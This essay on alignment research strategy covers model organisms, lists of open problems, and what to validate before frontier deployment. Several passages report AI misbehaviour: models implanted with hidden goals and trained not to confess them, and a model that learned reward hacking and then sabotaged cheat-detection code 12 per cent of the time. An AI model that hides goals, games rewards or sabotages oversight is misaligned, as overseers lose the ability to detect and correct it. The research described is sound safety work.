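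They also looked at models that had gone through the broad training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, and found little or no trace. This comparison is more worrying, because a tool that found implanted goals by reading such traces might miss a dangerous goal that developed during broad training. The weakness doesn't affect every use of a model organism. *Sleeper Agents* tested whether a behaviour would survive safety training, and a trace that only an interpretability tool can read matters less to that question than to whether such tools work.

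### The dispute over robustly useful settings

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's team advised researchers without a specific task in mind to explore "robustly useful settings", which resemble important aspects of future systems and look promising from several points of view. Examples include the behaviour of reasoning models and real cases of deception in deployed models. The team left constructed model organisms off the list, along with toy models, because their quirks may not generalise.

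A commenter replied that today's ordinary problems are an even worse guide. For example, prefilling may get secrets out of current models partly because they don't check for it. Researchers could give a model organism knowledge of such attacks and see whether prefilling still works. The commenter thought this test, though artificial, could give the opposite result from tests on ordinary models, and one more relevant to future systems.

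One of the post's writers answered that some of those future features are easy to reproduce now. Researchers can simulate a model that is resource-intensive to evaluate, and current models already show awareness of their situation. The writer was less sure that prompting could simulate a scheming model. The writer supported designing a model organism to test one specific thing that researchers expect in future models, but objected to exploring an organism freely and expecting the findings to generalise. The commenter basically agreed that free exploration should be done on ordinary models.

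The original post is consistent with this. It suggests building a model with a known goal and having others try to extract it, and expresses doubts only about attempts to build a *general* stand-in for a misaligned future model. The two sides still differed in emphasis. The commenter wanted research on new methods to use model organisms more, while the DeepMind side preferred a real model wherever it offered a good proxy, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did for recognising tests.

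Evidence supports both preferences. The readable traces support the DeepMind team's worry about quirks. *AuditBench* supports the commenter, because the artificial step of training models not to confess changed which tools worked. On models that had learned from demonstrations, the stricter concealment training removed most of the best tools' advantage.

### How far the biological analogy goes

Biologists can generalise from a worm to a person partly because the two share genes inherited from a common ancestor. AI models from different companies have no such ancestor, but they have similar architectures, learn from much of the same text and go through similar kinds of training. An AI model given a misaligned trait can also be closer to its target than any mouse is to a patient, because a developer can implant the trait in a copy of the model it plans to release.

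A copy of a model that has been deliberately given a misaligned trait shares everything with its target except the trait, which is the part researchers want to learn about. It resembles a mouse engineered to carry a human disease gene. Shared training is a good reason to expect the two models to have similar abilities, but a much weaker reason to expect an implanted goal to look like one that developed by accident. To check whether it does, researchers would need an accidental case to compare it with, a problem known as the extrapolator's circle.

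The mice with a mutated *SOD1* gene were most useful for patients whose disease had the same cause. By that standard, the best model organisms acquire their traits in a way that could happen in real training. Anthropic came closer to this in November 2025, when its researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on the kind of tasks used to train the company's commercial models. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways it had not been trained to. When asked to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time. The researchers still told the model how to cheat, but the misbehaviour grew out of a kind of training that companies use.

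Hubinger and colleagues recognised in 2023 that implanted misalignment might work differently from misalignment that arises naturally. They proposed implanting the same trait in several ways and trusting only the conclusions that held for all of them. *AuditBench* is partly such a test, and the conclusion that tools for examining a model's internals are useful did not hold for every way of implanting a trait.

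AI models also change much faster than the human body that geneticists study, since developers replace them every few months. The 2023 proposal therefore recommended preparing experiments that researchers could rerun on each new generation, and comparing models of gradually increasing capability. If a detection method works less well with each increase in capability, it may work worse still on the next model, even if no single model organism closely resembles that model.

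## What lists of open problems do for a field

In 1900 David Hilbert told a congress of mathematicians in Paris which unsolved problems he thought would advance their subject. He had time to present only ten, as the historian Grattan-Guinness notes, but the published version had 23. Mathematicians worked on them for much of the next century. Other fields, including AI alignment, now have their own lists.

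Hilbert (1900), in *Mathematical Problems*, wanted a problem to be clear and hard enough to entice people, but not completely inaccessible. He thought we often can't judge a problem's value in advance, because its value depends on what science gains from it. His example was Fermat's Last Theorem, which looked unimportant but led to Kummer's work.

He also thought that when mathematicians fail to answer a question, it is usually because they haven't completely solved some simpler one. He advised finding the simpler problems and solving them with concepts that generalise, so a trick that works only on the easier problem would not have satisfied him.

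### The third problem

If two polygons have the same area, we can always cut one into finitely many pieces and rearrange them into the other. In 1900 nobody had settled whether this also works for flat-faced solids of equal volume. Known proofs of the formula for a pyramid's volume relied on infinitely many ever smaller pieces, and Hilbert suspected that this was unavoidable. To settle the question, he asked for two tetrahedra with equal bases and heights that cannot be cut into matching pieces, even after adding matching pieces to both.

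His student Max Dehn found such a pair within months. Dehn's method gives each solid a number that cutting doesn't change. This number is the sum, over all edges, of the edge's length times f(θ), where θ is the angle between the two faces that meet there. The function f must satisfy f(α + β) = f(α) + f(β) and f(180°) = 0. If a cut divides an edge's length or its angle, the parts' contributions add up to the original amount. If a cut creates a new edge on a face or inside the solid, the angles around it add up to 180° or 360°, so their contributions cancel.

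Suppose two tetrahedra both have a height of 1 and stand on a right-angled triangle with two sides of length 1. The first has its top directly above the right-angled corner. Three of its edges have an angle of 90° and add nothing to the total, because f(90°) is half of f(180°), which is 0. The other three are √2 long and have an angle of about 54.7°, which is not a rational multiple of 180°. We can therefore choose f to be 1 at this angle, which makes the total 3√2. The second tetrahedron has its top above one of the sharp corners. Its angles are 45°, 60° and 90°, so its total is 0. Because the totals differ, neither tetrahedron can be cut up and reassembled into the other.

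The answer was no, but mathematicians kept Dehn's idea. In 1965 Jean-Pierre Sydler proved that if two solids have the same volume and the same total for every such rule, one can be cut into pieces and reassembled into the other.

### The tenth problem

Hilbert's tenth problem was to find a process that determines, in finitely many steps, whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. For instance, x² − 2y² = 1 has the solution x = 3, y = 2, but x² − 3y² = 2 has none. The wording presupposed that such a process exists.

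Nobody could prove that Hilbert's process doesn't exist until mathematicians had a definition of "process", which Alonzo Church and Alan Turing supplied in 1936. Turing also proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. This suggested trying to turn each program into an equation that has a solution exactly when the program stops. If that worked, Hilbert's process could determine whether any program stops, which Turing had shown to be impossible.

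By 1961 Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson had proved that if equations can have unknowns in the exponents, as in 2ˣ, no algorithm can decide for every such equation whether it has whole-number solutions. Hilbert had asked in his tenth problem about equations without such exponents. Robinson had already shown that the gap would close if someone found a single ordinary equation that forces one unknown to grow roughly exponentially with another. Yuri Matiyasevich constructed one from the Fibonacci numbers in 1970. The easier problem turned out to be a stepping stone that left one clearly described step, which took nine years.

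The proof that Hilbert's process was impossible also showed that equations can describe any set of numbers a computer can list. In 1976, for example, four mathematicians wrote down a polynomial in 26 variables whose positive values are exactly the primes.

### The sixth problem and secure foundations

In his sixth problem, Hilbert asked mathematicians to derive physics from axioms, as they do geometry. He mentioned probability and mechanics in particular. Andrey Kolmogorov gave probability its standard axioms in 1933. In mechanics, Hilbert wanted a rigorous account of how the motion of atoms leads to the laws for continuous materials such as fluids.

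*Hilbert's sixth problem* (Deng, Hani and Ma, 2025) derives the equations of fluid motion from Newton's laws in two steps. The first starts with hard balls that obey Newton's laws and derives Boltzmann's equation, which describes the statistics of a gas. The second derives the fluid equations from Boltzmann's equation. The second step requires the collision rate to grow without limit, so the first has to remain valid through a very large number of collisions. Oscar Lanford's 1975 derivation of the first step held only for a fraction of the average time between collisions.

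*Hilbert's sixth problem* applies to very thin gases. In three dimensions, the calculation keeps Nε² at a moderate size as the balls get smaller, where N is the number of balls and ε is their diameter. If Nε² = 1 and ε = 0.001, a million balls fill about 0.05 per cent of a unit box. If ε = 0.0001, a hundred million balls fill about 0.005 per cent. In liquid water, by contrast, the molecules are packed closely together.

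*On particles and waves* (2026), an account of the work for which Yu Deng won a Fields Medal, credits him and his two collaborators with carrying out the limiting processes Hilbert discussed, for this kind of gas. *Comment on "Hilbert's Sixth Problem"* (2025) objects that they derived the behaviour of a rescaled gas rather than a true fluid. It calls for a theory that covers every density and a derivation that doesn't pass through Boltzmann's equation. The first demand is fair if the goal is all of physics. The second goes beyond what Hilbert asked, since he took the idea from Boltzmann's own work. Hilbert never said what would count as finishing the sixth problem, so nobody can say when it will be finished. It has been useful mainly because people drew definite questions from it.

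Hilbert's larger aim was to make mathematics secure. His second problem asked for a proof that the axioms of arithmetic never lead to a contradiction, and in the 1920s he expanded this into a programme for all of mathematics. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent system of axioms can prove its own consistency if it includes basic arithmetic and a computer could list its axioms. Gerhard Gentzen proved arithmetic consistent in 1936, but he needed a principle that arithmetic can't establish.

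Hilbert therefore never got his guarantee, and most mathematicians carried on without it. But his programme required an exact definition of a proof as a series of steps that anyone could check mechanically, and computers now check proofs written to that definition.

### Conjectures with a route and problems with a prize

In 1949 André Weil published conjectures about how many solutions an equation has in a finite arithmetic, such as the remainders after division by a prime, and suggested how to prove them. For elliptic curves, the kind of equation Wiles studied, the number of solutions modulo 101 is always within about 20 of 102. Weil had proved similar limits for curves in general and conjectured counterparts in every dimension.

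He also noticed that the solutions are exactly the points left fixed by the map that raises each coordinate to the power p. Topologists already had a formula that counts a map's fixed points from the shape of the space. If someone could build versions of topology's tools that worked in finite arithmetic, most of the conjectures would follow. Alexander Grothendieck and his collaborators built such tools in the 1960s, and they transformed the study of equations. In 1973 Pierre Deligne used them to prove the last and hardest conjecture, though he bypassed Grothendieck's plan for that step, which relied on other unproved conjectures. The suggested route was valuable even though it was incomplete.

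In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a US foundation, chose seven problems and offered $1 million for a solution to each. The institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) says these problems require new structures and methods, and are not "arbitrary puzzles akin to fiendish crosswords". But the prize is for the solution itself. When the institute awarded Grigori Perelman the prize for the Poincaré conjecture in 2010, he refused it, saying that Richard Hamilton had contributed no less. Hamilton had invented the curvature method that Perelman used, and had solved special cases with it.

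### AI systems start solving listed problems

Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive said that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. Bloom labeled a problem "open" whenever he didn't know of a solution, and he replied that GPT-5 had found existing solutions in papers he hadn't known about.

New solutions soon followed. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly 1 apart, and conjectured in 1946 that the number grows barely faster than n. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* calls the conjecture the first somewhat famous problem that a language model had resolved.

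In September, OpenAI claimed that its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The company had first set small groups of agents to work on easier problems. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Roughly 10,000 agents then worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, and another model took 17 hours to translate the result into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

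Clay's official description of the problem accepts either a proof that flows with no external force always stay smooth or a proof that a flow can blow up, with or without a smooth external force. OpenAI's result uses such a force, so it could satisfy the official description and still leave the unforced case open. In November, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster claimed to have solved that case. On 11 September, Clay wrote that the problem had "apparently been settled".

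In October OpenAI released 706 results at once, by Understanding AI's count. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) describes downloading all the formal proofs OpenAI provided and confirming that they were internally consistent, though he didn't understand any of them. Such a check shows only that the code proves the statement written in it. A person still has to confirm that mathematicians care about that statement. OpenAI also warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

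On 20 November Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is part of Hilbert's eighth problem and also on the Clay list. The hypothesis is that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line, which would mean that the number of primes stays as close as possible to a known estimate. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two organisations that maintain Lean and its main library of mathematics certified that "both the statement and the proof" were correct. This is much stronger confirmation than either Navier–Stokes claim had received.

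### An easier version of the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge's account, quoted at length in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, begins with a toy setting where he had seen how to combine two ideas. He guided the work towards an analogous situation for the real problem, and Claude then supplied key steps.

He calls the argument a descendant of one by Sergei Stepanov, who in 1969 found a simpler proof of part of Weil's result about curves. That result is a version of the Riemann hypothesis in which polynomials over a finite field replace whole numbers. Stepanov limited the number of solutions an equation can have by constructing a polynomial that vanishes several times at each solution. If the polynomial has degree 600 and vanishes five times at each solution, the equation has at most 120 solutions.

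Whether a polynomial vanishes several times at a point depends on its derivatives, and whole numbers have no derivatives. Mathematicians had therefore known for decades what the easier version left out. According to Alpöge, the new proof imitates the repeated vanishing with a long chain of transformations, and Claude suggested how long the chain should be. His description deserves some caution because, Hindustan Times reports, he admitted that his summary of the parts Claude worked out "might make zero sense".

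### Whether an answer is enough

Many mathematicians have published theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis. Even if nobody ever understands the proof of the hypothesis, it makes those theorems unconditional. But hardly anyone had doubted the hypothesis, so learning that it was true was a small part of what people hoped for. Terence Tao had said in March that mathematicians prize such problems partly because solving them seemed to require new mathematics or an unsuspected connection between two areas.

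According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta Magazine that mathematics is really about asking why, and that this proof "doesn't answer it at all". Brian Conrad of Stanford thought it outrageous to release a proof without fully understanding it. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that something isn't a proof unless people can share it and gain understanding from it.

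Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago, who also thinks the goal is understanding, defended Alpöge, comparing him to someone who finds the right volume in a library of all possible books and takes it off the shelf. "Now the work on RH can begin," Calegari wrote. Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument greatly. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, told Scientific American that a proof people understand could be "something like a Rosetta Stone" linking branches of mathematics, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

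Calegari's position seems more reasonable, because a correct proof gives people something definite to study, though they may still not get what they want from it. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map, and for decades afterwards every known proof still needed a computer.

Incentives are also a problem, since a $1 million prize for an answer encourages people to claim a theorem before they have explained it clearly. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) notes that people now use Lean to do this. Tao argued in a 2026 lecture that mathematicians should give less credit for being first and more for what he calls proof digestion, which includes explaining a result and finding the right proof of it.

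The Clay Mathematics Institute considers awarding a prize only after a solution has been published and generally accepted, and at least two years have passed. The institute said in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) that its rules rest on correctness and on "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". It had not yet decided whether to give Alpöge the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, pointed out that the rules date from a "pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

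### Alignment's lists

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues published in 2016, describes five problems and illustrates them with a cleaning robot. The robot shouldn't knock over a vase in its way (side effects) or cover up a mess instead of cleaning it (reward hacking). It should behave well even though people can't check everything it does (scalable oversight). It shouldn't try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration) or assume that what it learned in an office applies in a factory (distributional shift).

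The problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" are clear and accessible, as Hilbert thought good problems should be, and each comes with suggested experiments. For side effects, researchers could build a toy world full of vases and see whether an agent learns to avoid them without being told to. The paper covers in much less detail how a solution would carry over to far more capable systems. This was partly deliberate, because Amodei and colleagues thought people could study accidents without invoking extreme scenarios.

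The five problems have developed differently since 2016. Turner made real progress on side effects but later judged his own method pointless for aligning AGI. Reward hacking has become more important since Anthropic linked it to broader misbehaviour in 2025. Scalable oversight originally referred to the problem that checking a robot's work took too many resources to do often. Researchers now use the term mainly for work that people may be unable to check however much effort they put in, so a complete solution to the original problem could have left the central difficulty unsolved.

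*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, by Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues (2021), groups its problems under robustness, monitoring, alignment and the wider systems around AI, and connects each group to part of the overall risk. Monitoring, for instance, is supposed to reduce people's exposure to a hazard. These connections show how work on each problem is meant to help, but the paper doesn't explain how to tell whether a method that works on today's models will work on later ones.

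Benchmark scores can also improve for the wrong reason. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Richard Ren and colleagues including Hendrycks, found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate closely with models' general capabilities. Developers could therefore appear to be solving a listed safety problem just by building bigger models.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), by Lee Sharkey, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues, separates problems with the methods from problems in applying them to particular goals, which makes it easier to ask what an improvement would be for. Many of the methodological problems concern sparse autoencoders and similar tools, and Google DeepMind's team lowered the priority of its own work on these tools that same year. Improving them may still be worthwhile, but a reader of the list can't tell what result would justify dropping a problem from it.

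The mathematical lists suggest that a list of open problems is better when it describes what would settle each one. Hilbert described the pair of tetrahedra that would settle his third problem, and Robinson described the equation that would finish the tenth. An alignment list might call for a tool that finds hidden goals in models trained not to confess them, and give the success rate it must reach on models its developers have never seen. It could add that the next step is to find a goal nobody implanted, and that researchers should drop the tool if it works only on models with obvious traces of fine-tuning.

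Alignment also has no equivalent of Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Mathematicians could accept a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before they understood it if Lean had checked every step. If an AI system proposed a method for aligning its successors, no program could certify that the method would work on them, so people would have to rely much more on understanding why it should.

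## Easier parts first or the hardest part first

Alignment researchers disagree about whether to start with the easier open problems or the hardest one. Hilbert advised looking for simpler problems and solving those, but a plan for aligning AI may contain one part so difficult that solving all the others achieves little.

### The case for the hardest part

The argument for starting with the hardest part has four premises:

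1. A plan works only if every necessary part of it works.
2. One part is much more likely to fail than the others.
3. If that part fails, most of the work on the others goes to waste.
4. Researchers can already make progress on that part, or at least find out whether it is hopeless.

Soares makes an argument of this kind in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022). He says researchers are neglecting the problem that an AI's capabilities will generalise further than its alignment. He expects an AI to become capable at some point in many areas outside its training, which he calls the sharp left turn, and he thinks the good behaviour its developers trained into it will probably not survive the change. He compares this to human evolution, which selected people for having descendants but produced people clever enough to invent birth control. In an earlier post,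 *A central AI alignment problem*, he wrote that working out how to aim such a system at anything looks harder to him than choosing what to aim it at.

Soares then goes through more than ten approaches and asks whether each would help with this difficulty if it succeeded. One proposal is to train AI systems to be truthful, so that people could ask them whether they were plotting anything. Soares objects that developers would first have to aim a highly capable system at truth, and nobody knows how to aim one even at diamond, which is a simpler concept. He is more favorable to Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, the idea that facts about the world lead very different minds to the same concepts. Soares doubts it will succeed but thinks success would solve a large part of the difficulty. He writes most of the proponents' replies himself and warns that he has probably misunderstood some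 of the plans.

He also concedes that "there is dignity in attacking a variety of other real problems," and he endorses doing so. He supports more work on interpretability and is glad that some people are trying to avoid the hard problem altogether. But he complains that there are many contingency plans and almost nobody working on the main plan, and he predicts "death by problem not assailed".

One exchange in the post is real. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman were working on image classifiers that learn from labelled faces with words written on them. In the labelled pictures the word always matches the expression, so a classifier could learn to rely on either one. Their algorithm also uses unlabelled pictures, such as a smiling face with "SAD" written on it, to detect that two rules are possible. Armstrong considered this a much simplified version of an AI whose goal has to change correctly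 when its model of the world changes. He said that theory had gone as far as it could, perhaps temporarily, and that the field now needed experiments. Gorman argued that researchers have to scale the alignment problem down to something they can start on today.

Soares replied that getting an AI to ask about ambiguous cases is a good simple tool, but it helps only if someone can already aim the AI at a concept. Armstrong answered in the comments that asking was a minor part of their method. Their underlying disagreement was about whether the classifier still included the central difficulty.

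Others questioned the second premise. Shah thought the sharp left turn was unlikely, so he worked on the situations he did expect. Ngo gave Soares's view a probability of roughly 20 per cent. Christiano agreed that researchers should look for the hardest difficulties, but only those concrete enough to show why a particular approach fails. He wasn't convinced that the sharp left turn was one of these. Wentworth objected that stating the problem concretely may be the hard part.

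Some people now doubt that alignment still has a part this hard. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough, though the article disagrees with him.

### The case for easier parts

The opposite argument has three premises:

1. Work on easier parts produces tools, skills and feedback about which methods work.
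2. These make the hard part easier, or reduce the danger even if nobody solves it.
3. Direct work on the hard part gives too little feedback to show whether it is succeeding.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team used similar reasoning in December 2025 when it called on more researchers to choose problems that give empirical feedback. In the discussion that followed, Ngo complained that much of the field had adopted a "marginalist" mindset, that whole areas were "not even aspiring" to solve misalignment, and that it seemed to him everyone had given up.

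Shah wanted Ngo to acknowledge that some people simply believe such work can substantially reduce the risk. His examples included AI control, which aims to prevent harm even from a model that tries to cause it, and monitoring the reasoning a model writes down. He argued that any of these could prevent a catastrophe, though people might not know beforehand that they had done enough. Another participant did not expect anything to "solve" alignment but thought incremental work could still greatly reduce the risk.

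Ngo conceded that "marginalist" had probably been the wrong word. He contrasted engineering with the more scientific work he wanted. He accepted that engineering might reduce the risk, but said this would involve "getting lucky" and that such work could easily do harm. Shah replied that almost any action, including a donation to charity, might do harm, and that he expected the work to be substantially positive overall.

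Shah also argued more generally that incremental work should be valuable unless success is already nearly certain or nearly hopeless. In complicated situations, he expects the chance of success to follow a logistic curve, which is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. On such a curve, an improvement that multiplies the odds by 1.5 does so from any starting point, raising a 50 per cent chance to 60 per cent but a 1 per cent chance to only about 1.5 per cent. Ngo put the chance of catastrophe below 50 per cent, so Shah found it odd that Ngo expected so little from engineering.

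Shah recognised some exceptions. For instance, there might be a 70 per cent chance that things will go well whatever people do and a 30 per cent chance that they will go badly whatever people do. Or people might be unable to tell which changes are improvements.

The curve also leaves out Soares's first premise. Suppose success requires both the hard part, with a 5 per cent chance, and everything else, with a 50 per cent chance. If the two are independent, the overall chance is 2.5 per cent. Raising the chance of everything else to 60 per cent increases the overall chance only to 3 per cent, while raising the chance of the hard part to 15 per cent increases it to 7.5 per cent. But if there is a way to avoid catastrophe without the hard part, improvements elsewhere can matter much more. Soares and Shah disagree largely about whether such a way exists.

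In *What just happened?* (2026), Ngo added a historical argument about reinforcement learning from human feedback, which began with simple behaviours in toy environments before OpenAI's safety researchers applied it to language models. Ngo thinks this work helped make ChatGPT possible, and that ChatGPT sped up AI development more than almost anything else. He argues that people can justify nearly any project by its marginal effects, because they can choose among many imagined futures. Christiano, who worked on the method, thinks it made little difference to ChatGPT's impact. Either way, work on an easier problem can have side effects that researchers ought to count.

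### A model of which task to do first

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, used to do the easy parts of a project first, and then often found an obstacle in the hard part that forced him to scrap the whole plan. In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, he works out when a different order would save time.

Suppose a project has two tasks, both of which must succeed. The easy one takes 30 minutes and has a 90 per cent chance of success. The hard one takes 4 hours and has a 40 per cent chance. If the first task attempted fails, the researcher gives up and spends no time on the other.

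If the researcher does the easy task first, there is a 10 per cent chance that it fails and saves the 240 minutes the hard task would take, an average saving of 24 minutes. If the researcher does the hard task first, there is a 60 per cent chance that it fails and saves the 30 minutes the easy task would take, an average saving of 18 minutes. The easy task should therefore come first, even though the hard one is six times as likely to fail. The hard task should come first if it takes only 2 hours, or if the easy one has a 95 per cent chance of success, because in either case doing the easy task first saves only 12 minutes on average.

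This calculation assumes that the researcher discovers a failure only at the end of a task. Steinhardt also considers the case where a failure can come to light at any moment, with the same probability in every minute of work. If a task takes t minutes and succeeds with probability p, its failure rate is

λ = −ln(p) / t

The failure rate is about 0.0035 a minute for the easy task and 0.0038 for the hard one. The hard task should now come first, because it is best to run into failures as early as possible.

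The answer flips because the researcher will often notice that the hard task is doomed well before the full four hours are up, which reduces the average time spent on it from 240 minutes to about 157. The easy task rarely fails, so its average hardly changes. Trying the hard task is now a much faster way to find out whether the project is doomed. But the order matters very little here, since doing the hard task first shortens the project by less than two minutes on average.

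A hard task may be slow, which is a reason to do it later, or likely to fail, which is a reason to do it earlier. Steinhardt gives the example of a 12-hour calculation with a 90 per cent chance of success and a 2-hour task with a 65 per cent chance. The 2-hour task should come first because it is both quicker and more likely to fail.

### Checking every part before finishing any

Steinhardt advises researchers to "de-risk all components (to the extent feasible), then execute", which means looking for a quick test of whether each part is feasible before completing any of them. For example, someone who needs to prepare a large dataset and then train a model on it could first download a few thousand examples and look at some by hand. Steinhardt thinks this is much better than just choosing the order in which to complete whole tasks.

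Suppose a 20-minute check would show for certain whether the hard task in the two-task project can succeed. Without the check, if failures appear only at the end of a task, the project takes 246 minutes on average with the easy task first. With the check, the average falls to about 118 minutes. A check that caught only half of the failures would reduce it to about 192 minutes, which is still a bigger reduction than any change of order could give.

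Another of Steinhardt's methods is to "cheat" on a difficult component, for instance by using information that won't be available in practice, to see how well the rest of the system could work. Alignment researchers do something similar when they use an answer key in place of a judge who can evaluate superhuman work. He warns that this may be counterproductive if the component is the project's main source of uncertainty, in which case cheating on everything else may be better.

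He also warns against concluding too much from one failed experiment, which may have tried only 0.1 per cent of the ways to carry out an idea. An explanation of why it failed is more valuable, because it can rule out many of the untried ways too. Soares's description of the sharp left turn is meant to explain why whole families of plans would fail, but it only rules them out if it is right.

### How well the model fits alignment

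Steinhardt admits that his numbers are made up and that researchers can't estimate such probabilities well. In alignment, nobody even has a complete list of the parts. Soares would give one part a very low chance of success, while Shah doubts that the problem Soares describes will arise. Researchers can use the model to work out what follows from each opinion, but not to determine which one is correct.

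When researchers discover failures also matters. Soares says his view does not predict that people will get much more advance evidence than they already have, so a method might look successful on every system until the sharp left turn. The hard task came second under a similar assumption, that researchers discover a failure only at the end of a task. If Soares is right, experiments on current systems are a poor way to start on his problem. Researchers would need arguments or theory that expose failures earlier, as Christiano's failure stories are meant to do.

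Steinhardt's researcher can abandon a doomed project and lose nothing more. People who want to avoid a catastrophe have to try another plan when one fails, and some of their earlier work may still be useful. If half of the easy task were reusable, doing the hard task first would save only 9 minutes on average instead of 18. Tools can further strengthen the case for easier work. If the easy task produced software that cut the hard one from four hours to three, the project would average 192 minutes with the easy task first and 252 with the hard task first. But Steinhardt notes that people who build tools early know less about what the tools should do.

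The parts may also depend on one another. If a problem has three steps and there are ten ways to do each, researchers who can test each step separately have 30 things to try, but they have 1,000 combinations if they can't tell whether a step works until the other two are right. In that case, someone who works only on the easy steps may finish them in a form that the hard step can't use.

A field's researchers can work on several parts at once, so they also have to decide how many people should work on each. Soares would be more hopeful if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred fairly independent approaches to the hard problem, even if he doubted every one. If each approach had an independent 2 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 87 per cent with a hundred approaches, but under 10 per cent with five. The approaches would have to be really different,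 because those that rely on the same mistaken assumption will all fail.

A deadline can also change which task should come first. Suppose the researcher has eight and a half hours for the two-task project, a backup plan would take four and a half, and failures appear only at the end of a task. Doing the hard task first leaves time for the backup if the hard task fails, which happens 60 per cent of the time. Doing the easy task first leaves time only if the easy task fails, which happens 10 per cent of the time. Starting with the easy task still saves more time on average, but the researcher is more likely to discover a failure too late for the backup. With nine hours, either order would leave enough time.

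If the deadline is too close for anyone to solve the hard part, easier work that reduces the danger by itself may be the better choice. Shah held roughly this position, although he based it on what such work can achieve, not on a particular date.

### Questions near to and far from existing knowledge

Steinhardt's project stops when something fails, but in science an answer to one question usually helps with others. *A Quest for Knowledge* (Carnehl and Schneider, 2021) models this by placing all possible questions on a line. Neighbouring questions tend to have similar answers, so a known answer helps people guess the answers near it. Guesses become less certain farther from the known answer, and beyond some point they are too poor to use.

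Suppose one answer is known, and the uncertainty about any other question equals its distance from that answer. A guess is worth 1 minus its uncertainty, or nothing if the uncertainty is above 1. A new discovery at a distance of 1 then adds about 0.83 to the total value of knowledge. At a distance of 3 it adds 1.5, the maximum, because people can also make fairly good guesses about everything in between. A discovery much further away adds only about 1, because the two answers are too far apart to help with the same questions.

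In Carnehl and Schneider's model, researchers choose questions closer to existing knowledge than would be best for society. They do this because more distant questions take more effort to answer, and because they don't take into account how their discoveries will help their successors. Carnehl and Schneider cite evidence from biomedical chemistry that cautious research strategies are more common than risky ones.

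Carnehl and Schneider use "moonshot" for a discovery further from existing knowledge than is immediately worthwhile. In the example, an answer at a distance of 6 adds only about 1.15 in value at first. But it also reduces the uncertainty about the question halfway there from 3 to 1.5, which gives the next researcher a better chance of answering that question. They find that a funder should encourage moonshots if society is patient and the cost of research is neither very low nor very high.

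This gives some support to both sides. Researchers left to themselves may stay too close to what they already know, as Soares complains, but the best question is usually not the most distant one. Part of a moonshot's value comes from the work that follows it, so it is less valuable if powerful AI will arrive before anyone can do that work. The model also treats every question as equally important, which is not true of alignment. If Soares is right that one distant answer is necessary for survival, nearby discoveries are valuable mainly when they help people reach it.

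## What should be shown before a method moves to frontier systems

A method that works in a toy setting still has to be tried on a frontier system, where mistakes are more serious. What researchers should show beforehand depends on their claim, which might be that a training procedure reliably produces aligned models, or only that one particular trained model is aligned.

Researchers have to run a procedure many times to support a claim about it. Suppose a laboratory trains 20 models from different random starting points and all 20 pass every test. A procedure that fails one time in ten would still have a 12 per cent chance of producing 20 good models in a row. Nobody can afford to train a frontier system 20 times, so researchers repeat the procedure on small models and have to argue that it works the same way on large ones.

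Testing a single model many times takes far fewer resources than testing many models. If a model gets through 10,000 tests without misbehaving, it probably misbehaves less than about 0.03 per cent of the time in similar situations. But the next model may behave differently, and so may this one if its developers train it further or give it different work. For example, a model that has learned to help the inhabitants of a simulated town may not help people outside the simulation.

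### Four conditions

Published proposals suggest four conditions for moving a method to frontier systems. Its effect should hold or grow as models get larger. The method should beat simple baselines, and it should still work on realistic data and in blind tests. Researchers should also list the known differences between their setting and frontier systems.

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues propose a checklist for interpretability research that covers much of this. They want researchers to use large models and naturally occurring data, beat standard methods such as prompting and fine-tuning, and show that results hold across settings and random seeds.

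Testing a method on models of several sizes matters because the method can work on all of them and still become less effective as models grow. If it removes 80 per cent of failures in a model with 1 billion parameters, 70 per cent at 4 billion and 60 per cent at 16 billion, then on the same trend it would remove only 10 per cent at 16 trillion. Hubinger and colleagues recommended comparing models of gradually increasing capability for this reason. Such testing requires computing power and often access to the models' weights. Orgad and colleagues point out that most interpretability methods need these weights, which the developers of the most powerful models usually keep private.

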